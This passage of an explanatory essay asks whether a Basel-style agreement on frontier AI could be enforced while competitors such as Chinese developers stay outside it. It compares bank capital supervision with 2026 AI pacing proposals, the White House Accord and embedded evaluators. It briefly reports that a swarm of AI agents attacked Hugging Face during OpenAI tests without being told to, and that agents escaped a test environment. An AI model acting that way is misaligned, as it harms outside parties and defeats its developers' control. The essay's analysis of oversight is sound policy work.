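# Can a Basel-style agreement on AI be enforced while competitors stay outside it?

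## What would a Basel-style agreement on AI be?

A Basel-style agreement on AI would be common safety standards for the most capable AI systems, which a small group of countries accepts and each country enforces under its own laws. The name comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where bank supervisors have worked this way since the 1970s. No such agreement exists yet for AI. The idea drew attention in 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies began to call for shared standards and, in some cases, for limits on the speed of development.

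In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing", which means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which sped up the whole field. The other was that a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests at OpenAI, though nobody had told them to. The essay proposes putting outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. A limit on speed puts a company that accepts it at a disadvantage, because competitors that haven't accepted it can carry on as before.

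### The bank committee behind the name

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich economies set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank, disturbed markets well beyond Germany. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, the public authorities that inspect banks and can order them to change their practices. They agree on standards for how banks should guard against losses, and each member then writes the standards into its own country's rules. The best-known standards concern capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. The committee says it now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

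Four features make an agreement "Basel-style". It has few members, which helps because the Basel Committee decides by consensus. The Council on Foreign Relations lists twelve founding countries, and even the Committee's later membership of 28 jurisdictions is a small part of the world. Members also agree on common minimum standards. Under the Committee's *Charter*, a member may set stricter rules, and a member that cannot copy the text word for word should come as close to the same result as it can.

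The agreement also lacks the force of a treaty. Under its Charter, the Basel Committee has no authority over its members, and its decisions have no legal effect. Testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2023) described the standards as no more than informal recommendations under American law, which regulators can turn into rules only where a statute already gives them the power. The fourth feature is therefore enforcement by each member's own authorities. National supervisors can fine or close a bank, which the Basel Committee cannot do, so without their enforcement the agreement would be only a pledge.

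### Who compares AI with banking

The comparison with Basel predates the pacing debate. Fortune (2024) reported that in January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, cited cooperation on financial stability as an example for AI. He warned that the world would be less likely to find the right solution without a coordinated global response. Two years later, after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, an article in Tech Policy Press recommended the Committee's methods to online safety regulators. It argued that supervisors who align their oversight stop a multinational firm from playing one regulator off against another. This is a real benefit, but it concerns firms that already have a supervisor.

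Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) applied the Basel comparison to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Several of their chief executives had met the G7 heads of government at Évian in June 2026 and proposed a common standards body. The commentary urged governments to accept the proposal, on condition that civil society takes part and the standards are enforced. It cited the Basel Committee and the Financial Action Task Force as examples to follow. The Task Force sets standards against money laundering and can blacklist countries that ignore them.

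Brookings, however, wrongly credits G7 leaders with creating the Committee after the 2008 financial crisis. Basel III, the third generation of the capital rules, came after that crisis, when the Committee was already more than thirty years old. The error matters for anyone who hopes to copy the model quickly, because the supervisors who wrote Basel III already had a forum, a staff and decades of practice in dealing with one another.

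*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) offers the most detailed adaptation of Basel III to AI, matching six of its mechanisms with AI counterparts. The six include a stricter tier for the most important institutions, compulsory disclosure, and "living wills", which are plans for an orderly shutdown written in advance.

One is the risk-weighted capital requirement. A bank multiplies each of its assets by a weight that reflects how risky the asset is, adds up the results, and must hold capital in proportion to the total. Riskier lending therefore demands a thicker cushion. Mehta's substitute for the risk-weighted total is a score called effective compute-at-risk:

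ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the effective processing power used to train the model. A runs from 0 to 1 and measures how freely the model can act on its own, compared with the most autonomous system in the industry. R, also from 0 to 1, measures how many users and other systems the model could affect, compared with the most widely deployed one. To use invented numbers, a model with A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 scores 0.4 × C. If the developer seals the same model inside a test environment and R falls to 0.05, the score drops to 0.04 × C. A high score obliges the developer to arrange independent audits, isolate the model's network more tightly and release it more slowly. Because a sealed model can gain reach very quickly once somebody connects it to other systems, Mehta would not let R fall to zero for the most capable models.

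The other is the counter-cyclical buffer, which under Basel III lets supervisors demand extra capital during a lending boom and relax the demand afterwards. As a guide, they use the gap between the ratio of credit to national output and that ratio's long-run trend. For AI, Mehta proposes replacing this gap with a "capability surge index", based mainly on how fast the combined ECAR of the most important developers is rising. A jump in the index is meant to lead to tighter safety requirements across the industry, but the authority makes the final decision and must respond to the index publicly. Of the six mechanisms, this one comes closest to pacing, because it makes rapid progress itself a reason for stricter rules.

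Mehta acknowledges that the parallel with banking is imperfect. AI capability does not appear on a balance sheet that accountants can audit, as a bank's capital does. A central bank can flood a failing financial system with money, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a misaligned AI system that has spread. A more important gap for the problem of outsiders is that Mehta assumes the major developers will comply, and leaves those that refuse to later work. Mehta does recognise that uneven adoption creates havens, and suggests that agreement among the United States, the European Union and "a third major jurisdiction" would do much to deter companies from moving to them, but does not name the third. If it were Britain or Japan, the members' strongest competitors would still be outside the agreement.

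Amodei's essay uses banking more narrowly. It cites the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent for giving outside evaluators the access of an employee, but it does not ask for an AI version of the Basel Committee. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) objects that even this limited borrowing leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The supervisor can escalate through known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately take action such as blocking a dividend. An evaluator with a desk, a pass and the right to publish has none of these protections or powers. The objection seems right, and it bears on the fourth Basel feature because access helps an authority enforce a rule but does not create that authority.

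Most company proposals are modeled on bodies other than the Basel Committee. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a July 2026 survey of the chief executives' plans, found three. Amodei wanted an AI version of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a broker-funded body that polices brokers under government oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. By September, the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body similar to FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

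"Basel-style" is mostly a label that outside commentators apply, and the companies rarely use it. But the Basel model conflicts less with the FAA and FINRA models than it seems to. The FAA and FINRA are domestic institutions, and a Basel-style agreement needs a domestic institution in every member country to implement the common standard. In the United States, that institution could be an FAA for AI.

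### Who would sign, and who would stay outside

The most likely signatories are the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the American president on September 29, 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race between AI companies, notes that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop. It is not yet a Basel-style agreement, because only one government took part and the companies themselves made the promises. In banking, supervisors make the commitment, and banks in member countries have to follow the resulting rules.

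How much companies outside the agreement matter depends on how developers build and spread AI models. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient and argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in it.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it and alter it. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, Shepard and Eastland quote Amodei's complaint that it is hard to put guardrails on these models or monitor their use. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to station a supervisor.

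Finally, a developer can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This technique, called distillation, needs much less compute than training from scratch. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. Amodei has a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to the models that others distil.

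The American companies Microsoft and Amazon both train their own models but are not among the accord's six companies. Congress can still bind every developer that operates in the United States, whether or not it has signed the accord, and Amodei has proposed that it should. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the legislative outline he published on November 30, which includes independent safety tests and a government power to block models that fail.

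Washington can't regulate companies in allied countries as easily as their own governments can. American law can set conditions on what the French developer Mistral sells in the United States, for example, but French and European authorities have jurisdiction over its training runs in Europe. The Basel Committee's founders faced a similar problem, because supervisors in friendly countries each saw only part of a business that crossed borders. If an allied government joins the agreement, its companies come under the rules too.

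Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are the hard case, because no member government could order them to follow a standard that Beijing had not adopted. Hassabis wants the proposed standards body to test every frontier model regardless of origin, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* notes that the plan does not explain how an American body would compel a Chinese company to submit one. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed why this matters. Shepard and Eastland describe it as an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official said the government had evidence that Moonshot had distilled American models to build it, but China denies that its developers have used distillation unfairly.

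The Basel Committee is a weaker precedent for AI than its admirers suggest, because its members include the West's main rivals. *International organizations*, published by Poland's financial supervisor, KNF, lists China and Russia among them. An AI agreement among democracies would copy the Committee's form but leave out one of its more important members.

### Two questions inside "enforceable"

Asking whether such an agreement is enforceable can mean asking about compliance or about effectiveness. Compliance is whether the signatories do what they agreed to do. Effectiveness is whether the agreement reduces the danger it was made to reduce, whoever causes that danger. An agreement that does well on one may not do well on the other.

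Suppose every signatory promises to hold back any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and they all keep the promise. Three months later, an outsider publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Even with full compliance, the agreement has delayed the risk by three months. The enforcement gap is the part of the risk that the agreement cannot reduce because outsiders are not bound by it.

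An AI agreement could fail even if every developer in the world joined and complied, because its standard might require the wrong things. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, companies that comply with the White House Accord keep racing and still put half their compute into research, because the accord barely changes what each company gains from speeding up. Its audits can make the companies more careful, which lowers the risk somewhat, but they don't slow the companies down.

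The two questions also affect each other. A signatory has more reason to cheat or leave as it sees an outsider catching up. In the passage that Rosenbacke and colleagues discuss, Amodei concedes that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. Outsiders would therefore also influence what signatories were willing to promise.

How much the gap matters depends on the risk. When agents escape from a developer's own test environment, as they did at OpenAI, better safeguards at that developer reduce the danger regardless of what happens in China. But those safeguards do nothing to prevent the misuse of a downloadable model that someone else released.

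## How are the Basel bank rules enforced, and on whom?

National supervisors enforce the Basel rules on the banks they license, but nobody can enforce the rules on countries. A member country that weakens the standards can expect a poor grade in a published review, and its banks may face some trouble abroad. The risk of such trouble, and the higher rates that lenders charge poorly supervised banks, also led many countries without a seat on the Basel Committee to adopt its rules. Designers of an AI agreement would most like to copy this adoption by non-members, but it depended heavily on features peculiar to banking.

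### From a failed bank to a global standard

In June 1974 German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt before the New York trading day had ended. Banks that had already paid Herstatt in marks did not get the dollars it owed them. That October the Franklin National Bank of New York also failed, after its traders had tried to make up for other losses by speculating in currencies. The Basel Committee grew out of these failures. At its first meeting the chairman said that members should learn from one another, and that the Committee was not there to make national methods uniform.

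The Basel Committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided supervision of a bank's foreign offices between the home authority, which oversees the parent bank, and the host authority in the country where the office operates. According to the Committee, the aim was that no bank should escape supervision and that the supervision should be adequate. The Concordat did little to make supervision adequate. It set no standard for how good the supervision had to be, and the members did not publish the text for five years.

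The weakness became obvious in July 1991, when regulators in several countries shut the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). BCCI had a holding company in Luxembourg and a large subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked in London. No supervisor saw the whole bank, and fraud went on inside it for years. In 1992 the Committee turned parts of the Concordat into minimum standards and invited supervisors elsewhere to endorse them.

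The Committee had taken up bank capital a decade earlier, during the Latin American debt crisis, when it saw the big international banks' capital shrinking while their risks grew. The 1988 accord, now known as Basel I, required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. The Committee wanted to make the banking system more stable and to remove the advantage banks had where national capital requirements were low. In September 1993 it confirmed that the Group of Ten's main international banks met the minimum.

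Later versions were much more complicated. An amendment in 1996 let banks use their own statistical models to calculate part of their capital requirement, and Basel II (2004) tailored requirements more closely to each bank's risks. The financial crisis of 2007–09 exposed banks with too much debt and too little cash. Basel III, which the members agreed in 2010 and completed in 2017, raised the capital requirement and added rules on liquidity. It also introduced the "output floor", which limits how far a bank can lower its requirement by using its own models.

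### What a checkable standard looks like

A capital ratio is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Take an invented bank with $1 billion of assets and $47 million of capital, under weights like those of the 1988 accord:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $200 million | 0% | $0 |
| Home mortgages | $400 million | 50% | $200 million |
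| Loans to companies | $400 million | 100% | $400 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | | $600 million |

The ratio is 47 ÷ 600, or 7.8%, so the bank is $1 million of capital short of the 8% minimum. It can raise the $1 million from shareholders, or it can swap $12.5 million of company loans for government bonds, which cuts the weighted total to $587.5 million and lifts the ratio to 8%. An examiner who doubts the ratio can recalculate it from the loan files.

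The result depends heavily on the weights, though. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would lower the weight on company loans from 100% to 95% for most banks other than the largest. That change alone would cut the invented bank's weighted total to $580 million and raise its ratio to 8.1%, so the bank would pass with the same loans and capital.

Banks have more discretion when they use their own models. The Committee found a worrying spread in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets, and at the height of the financial crisis many people stopped believing the published ratios. Basel III therefore adds a cruder test, the leverage ratio, which ignores the risk weights. The invented bank's leverage ratio is 47 ÷ 1,000, or 4.7%, above the international minimum of 3%. *Courting Crisis* (Kress, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz, 2026) explains that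 risk weights are more precise than the leverage ratio but easier to exploit.

### From the Basel text to a bank's books

Enforcement begins with the members agreeing on the rules by consensus. A country with a large banking system can therefore hold out for terms that suit its banks, and Basel II took almost six years to prepare. But consensus also gives a say to every government whose supervisors will later have to apply the rules.

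Countries then give the text legal force by writing their own rules. American regulators must publish a draft, take comments and vote on a final version, and Congress can intervene at any point. In the European Union, Parliament and the member governments also have a say. Banks can lobby again at this stage, and countries can drop or weaken what they accepted in Basel.

Once a rule is in force, supervisors check that banks follow it. They collect regular reports, send in examiners and decide whether a bank may use its own models. A bank whose capital falls into the buffer above the minimum faces limits on dividends and other payouts. If its capital falls far enough, American regulators must normally take the bank over within months. The rules bind through this supervision, which depends on national budgets and politics. The Federal Reserve has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%, according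 to *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2026), a dissent by a member of its board.

Since 2012 the members have also reviewed one another's rules against the Basel text and published grades. In December 2025 reviewers rated Britain's rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", the second-highest grade, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). Publishing the results does some good, since *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* reports that reviewers found 98 flaws in national versions of Basel III, 32 of them material, and that authorities had dealt with most of them. But a bad grade does not force a member to change its rules. In 2014 reviewers judged the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the Union kept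 some of the exemptions responsible for the grade.

Peer review is also slow. The Basel Committee plans to review American leverage rules in the second quarter of 2027 and the new American risk weights in the second quarter of 2029. Its members had agreed to have those weights in force from January 2023.

The strongest sanction is the host country's power to restrict a foreign bank's local operations or refuse to let it open. Under the 1992 standards, a host authority can do this if it finds the bank's home supervision inadequate. The United States wrote a similar test into law in 1991, after the BCCI scandal. In the mid-1990s, American regulators also expelled Japan's Daiwa Bank, even though Japan was an ally, after the bank concealed a trading loss of $1.1 billion.

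Market access gave China a reason to improve its bank supervision before it joined the Basel Committee in 2009. In 2007 the Federal Reserve let China Merchants Bank open a New York branch, the first such approval for a mainland Chinese bank since the 1991 law. Before approving the branch, the Federal Reserve had to find that Chinese authorities were working towards supervising the bank as a whole.

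The Basel standards don't cover lenders that are not banks. Members promise to apply the standards to their internationally active banks, and many apply simpler rules to smaller ones. Investment funds and other non-bank lenders compete for some of the same business under lighter rules, so banks face competitors outside the standards at home as well as abroad. A Federal Reserve (2026) statement argues that many existing requirements pushed activity into this sector without making the system much safer. Kress, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz reply that American banks gained market share between 2011 and 2016, while their requirements were rising. Where business does move and creates danger, they would extend the rules to the new lenders. A national legislature can do that to companies in its own country, but not to a foreign AI developer.

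### Why countries outside the Committee adopted the rules

The Committee reports that the 1988 accord spread to virtually all countries with active international banks, a number usually put at more than 100. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, surveyed non-members about Basel II in the mid-2000s. More than 80 of the roughly 100 that answered intended to adopt it.

Non-member countries adopt the Basel rules partly because their banks want access to foreign markets. A bank that wants a branch in London or New York has to satisfy the host authority. It also borrows from foreign banks and investors, who can charge more or refuse to lend if they distrust its accounts, and reporting a familiar capital ratio helps reassure them. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank added pressure by assessing countries' bank supervision against the Basel Committee's principles.

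Supervisors from outside the Group of Ten helped the Committee write a 1996 report on cross-border supervision, which supervisors from 140 countries later endorsed. They also helped draft its 1997 general principles of supervision. Countries outside the Group could therefore follow the Committee's lead without feeling that they were merely taking orders.

Governments often adopted the Basel rules on paper without fully applying them. Andrew Walter, in *Governing Finance* (2008), studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. He used the term "mock compliance" for cases where governments passed the international rules and then let banks or supervisors ignore them when they became burdensome. Emily Jones and colleagues found similar cases in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020). The book's chapter on Angola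 uses a Portuguese expression, "for the English to see", for rules that a government adopts mainly to satisfy foreigners.

So the number of countries that adopted the rules overstates how far the rules spread. But it shows that countries outside the agreement wanted to look compliant, which gave foreign supervisors and lenders a way to press them. An AI developer might similarly announce a safety policy to win foreign customers without fully following it, and its internal practice would be harder for others to check than a bank's accounts.

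### Cooperation or pressure?

Political scientists disagree about why governments accepted the 1988 accord. The dispute matters for AI because it concerns whether a shared danger is enough to get a reluctant competitor to join.

Ethan Kapstein's *Between Power and Purpose* (1992), like his earlier work, starts from a dilemma that every bank regulator faced after the debt crisis. Regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, but a country that acted alone would handicap its own banks against foreign rivals. In Kapstein's account, central bankers shared an interest in stability, and the accord's common minimum let them pursue it together without that handicap. Kapstein also gives power a role. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital standard of their own, and the prospect that two dominant financial centres would apply it to foreign banks helped bring the other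 countries to an agreement.

*Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), by Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, treats that pressure as central. Congress had agreed in 1983 to give more money to the International Monetary Fund, and many voters saw this as a rescue of the banks that had lent to Latin America. In return, Congress wanted tighter regulation. American banks objected that higher capital requirements would help their Japanese rivals, which held less capital relative to their assets and were expanding fast. An international standard let American politicians satisfy the voters and shift part of the cost onto Japanese banks. In this account, Japan accepted because having its banks excluded from New York and London would have been worse.

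The details of the deal fit neither account fully. Japan won the right to count 45% of its banks' unrealised gains on shares towards their capital, which made the rules easier to meet while the Tokyo stock market was booming. John Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained from the news of the accord. This suggests that any American plan to take away the Japanese advantage failed at first, more than it suggests that there was no such plan. The American law of 1983 required regulators to set minimum capital levels and to seek an international agreement at the same time, and the accord's aim of removing "competitive inequality" is hard to explain by stability alone.

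Beth Simmons argues in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) that the need for pressure to spread a dominant financial centre's rules depends on whether other countries have their own reasons to copy them, and on how much those countries harm the centre if they don't. Countries had strong reasons to copy bank capital rules, because markets rewarded well-capitalised banks. Their reasons to copy money laundering rules were weak, because a country with lax rules could attract business while the crime happened elsewhere, so the leading countries had to apply political pressure.

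The evidence suggests that shared fear of bank failures made a capital standard conceivable, while American and British control of two indispensable markets determined when it came and who had to join. Japan was also an American ally and did a lot of business in both markets. China's position in AI differs in both respects.

### What happened when the United States fell behind

American regulators proposed the last parts of Basel III in July 2023, in a package known as the "Basel endgame". It would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by nearly 20%, according to *Basel Endgame*, an earlier essay by Kress, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz. The banks fought it and regulators abandoned it. Banking Dive reports that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, tried again with a 9% increase. That version also failed.

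The essay argues that the two sides confused whether to adopt the international rules with whether banks needed more capital. The United States could have adopted the rules, made offsetting cuts elsewhere to keep total requirements the same, and debated the need for more capital separately. Instead, opposition to an increase in domestic requirements also defeated the international commitment.

European and British authorities delayed parts of their own rules, citing American inaction. Some European lawmakers suggested penalising American banks, which would have applied the host-country sanction to the Committee's most powerful member. The European Commission instead moved towards looser rules. In May 2026 it was planning permanent changes to its rules on trading risk so that European banks could compete on equal terms with American ones, according to *European Commission plans permanent changes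 to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026). Mondaq's *Daily FSR Update* (2026) reported that by August the European Parliament and the Council were examining a legal act to modify those rules.

On March 19, 2026, American regulators published a proposal that would adopt the rest of Basel III in name while reducing the burden on banks. Together with changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, it would lower the largest banks' requirements for the best-quality capital by 4.8%. Barr cast the only vote against it on the Fed's seven-member board. In his dissent, he counted more than 20 material departures from the Basel standard, all toward weaker requirements, and warned of a "race to the bottom" among countries.

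For trading risk, Basel III's output floor uses a standard formula to stop a bank's own model from producing too low a requirement. The American proposal departs from the agreed text by dropping this floor and turning the formula into a ceiling. If a bank's model gave a requirement of $5 billion and the formula gave $4 billion, the bank could hold $4 billion, even though the risk was higher by its own model's estimate.

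Supporters can fairly say that the proposal would not return banks to their pre-2008 condition. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes the reduction as modest and says capital would stay substantially above its pre-crisis level. Kress and the two economists write that the cut for the largest banks would lower the ratio of best-quality capital to risk-weighted assets across the banking system from 13.4% to about 12.9%. That drop is small, but its effect on the other members may be larger, because each now has a powerful example to cite when its own banks ask for relief.

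The rules were still not final in early December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that banks still wanted changes, including lighter treatment of unused credit lines, but that their executives no longer expected major ones.

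The rest of the Committee has made slow progress. The Basel Committee reports that by September 30, 2026, three quarters of the member jurisdictions had published rules for the final Basel III standards, and 47% had put all the standards into effect. The output floor was in force in around 85%. These figures exclude Russia, which has not updated its status since 2021.

The Basel agreement still stands, but its largest member, the United States, has been able to delay and rewrite its commitments with few consequences. The other members could have imposed a sanction, but they mostly chose to match the United States instead. An AI agreement that depended on the United States would run the same risk even without a Chinese competitor.

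### Would Basel's conditions hold for AI?

An international bank needs a licence from each host country and usually needs to borrow abroad, often in dollars, so foreign authorities and lenders can question how it is supervised. AI developers also depend on foreigners for advanced chips and, if they sell services abroad, for customers and often local approval. This dependence is fairly strong for chips and paid services but weak for free open-weight models, which a developer can publish without opening a branch anywhere. Chinese developers also have a very large home market, which makes them less dependent on foreign customers.

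Bank supervisors can also measure capital, a sum of money that auditors have long experience of checking. The figures can still be misleading. Silicon Valley Bank reported strong capital ratios before it failed in 2023, because accounting rules let it carry many of its bonds at their original cost after rising interest rates had cut their value. AI has no agreed equivalent of capital. Supervisors could count the chips and electricity used to train a model, but proposed measures of what the model can do, including Mehta's compute-at-risk score, depend much more on judgement. A weak measure would cause trouble even among willing signatories, and more with outsiders, because they could dispute the result and nobody would have access to their records.

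Legal power is the condition governments could most easily create. Bank supervisors had authority over their banks before they met in Basel, and national law let them turn a common text into orders. The White House accord with AI companies has no penalties. Congress and allied legislatures could create that authority over companies within their reach by giving a regulator the power to inspect developers and block unsafe models, but this would not give them any power over training in China.

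Finally, a country with lax bank rules usually suffers the consequences itself. When a bank holds too little capital, its shareholders take the first losses, and its home government often has to deal with the rest. In 2008, Iceland's three largest banks failed within days and its economy went into a deep recession. British and Dutch savers with money in an Icelandic online bank were hurt too, but Iceland had good reason to want safer banks afterwards.

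A country's own incentive to adopt AI safeguards depends on the kind of harm. If a system escapes its developer's control, the developer and its home country may be among the first victims, which gives Beijing its own reason to want good safeguards. But if someone uses a downloadable model to attack a hospital or a bank on another continent, the developer may lose nothing. That puts misuse closer to money laundering than to bank capital in Simmons's scheme. Governments put pressure on money-laundering havens, partly through the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist, rather than waiting for them to see the benefit of stricter rules.

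## What would hold the American companies to an agreement they had signed?

At present, very little would hold the American companies to such an agreement. Since July 2026 the leading American developers have made a series of safety promises, but most carry no penalty, and each company can withdraw its own. A joint limit on the pace of development might be illegal unless the government took part. The laws that bind the companies now mostly govern what they publish and report.

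### From a letter to a signed accord

The proposals differ most in what would happen to a company that broke its word.

| Proposal or promise (2026) | Who would check | What they would measure | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, late July | Nobody | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Hassabis's standards body, July | An industry body under government oversight | How frontier models perform in its tests | Undecided |
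| Amodei's three steps, September 12 | Outside evaluators working inside each company | Whether the company keeps its safety commitments | A report by the evaluators |
| White House Accord, September 29 | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Whether the company's own controls work | Repairs by the company itself |
| Amodei's principles for a law, November 30 | Government agencies or licensed auditors | Dangerous capabilities, against a regulator's thresholds | A ban on release |
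| OpenAI's capability limits, November 30 | Not stated | Perplexity and other tests | Not stated |

In their letter, the employees asked governments to support an international effort to develop the tools that deliberate pacing would need, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter could not bind the companies, because the signers don't decide what their employers train.

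FINRA, which Hassabis takes as his model, can fine a broker or expel it from the business. It has that power because federal law requires firms that trade securities for the public to join. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a counterpart called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Unless Congress requires membership, a developer that dislikes a ruling could quit and keep selling its models.

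A company can take Amodei's first step, letting in outside evaluators, on its own. The second step, joint limits among companies in democratic countries, needs an agreement. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering one, describes possible terms. For example, if a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified alignment tests before going further. Companies might also cap the compute used for training or restrict the use of AI to improve AI. The third step, coordination with China, is a matter for governments.

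So far the companies have signed only the White House Accord. It makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company promises controls against cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and against models that break into other systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass while meeting very different standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

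The White House and the signatories set deadlines on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. A company that misses a deadline does not risk a fine, but it does risk bad publicity and the president's anger, which may matter to firms that want federal contracts.

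By November, Amodei was arguing that only a law could make the whole industry comply. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements of his proposal: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes the proposal in detail. A regulator would set capability thresholds, and developers could not train or deploy models beyond them without adequate safeguards. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer also could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of this wait on its own.

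OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which would rise as safeguards improved. The company says that pausing training of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. That is a good argument for shared checks, but UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that crossed a limit.

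### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would have access similar to an employee's. They would use it to check whether a company follows its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine the training process as well as the finished model.

Access to the training process matters for pacing because tests on a finished model can't show when its developer started work. Anthropic announced in November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. An evaluator who could read the company's plans and its chips' activity records could check both dates. The 14-day wait would be harder to police because someone has to decide whether each experiment is safety work, which Anthropic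 allows during the wait, or capability work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has shown how much an evaluator can learn. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Their summary, available in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists internal data on training and compute, test results for unreleased models, and interviews. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included along with public ones.

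Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose how far they depended on the missing material, but readers have to trust much of what it says without seeing the evidence. Bank examiners' findings are usually secret too, but their agencies can act on secret evidence, while METR's only sanction is publication, which redactions weaken.

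Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to giving evaluators employee-like access, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that neither has fully done so, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. A developer can have an honest reason to withhold access, and an evaluator without legal powers can't tell when a stated reason is a pretext.

The accord leaves each company to find its own auditor, and in ordinary corporate auditing the client pays the auditor and can change firms. METR has traditionally relied on donations and declined fees from developers for its evaluations. This makes it more independent, but donations may not be enough to fund permanent teams at six companies. American national banks also pay for their supervision, through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their examiner. An AI law could copy this by charging every frontier developer a levy and letting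 a public agency assign the evaluators.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Evaluators need a way to measure capability to check whether a model stays within a limit on it. OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers then test the model on text it has not seen and record the probability it gave each token that actually came next.

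Suppose the test text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The "loss" is the average of the negative logarithms:

loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.25) ÷ 4 = 1.04

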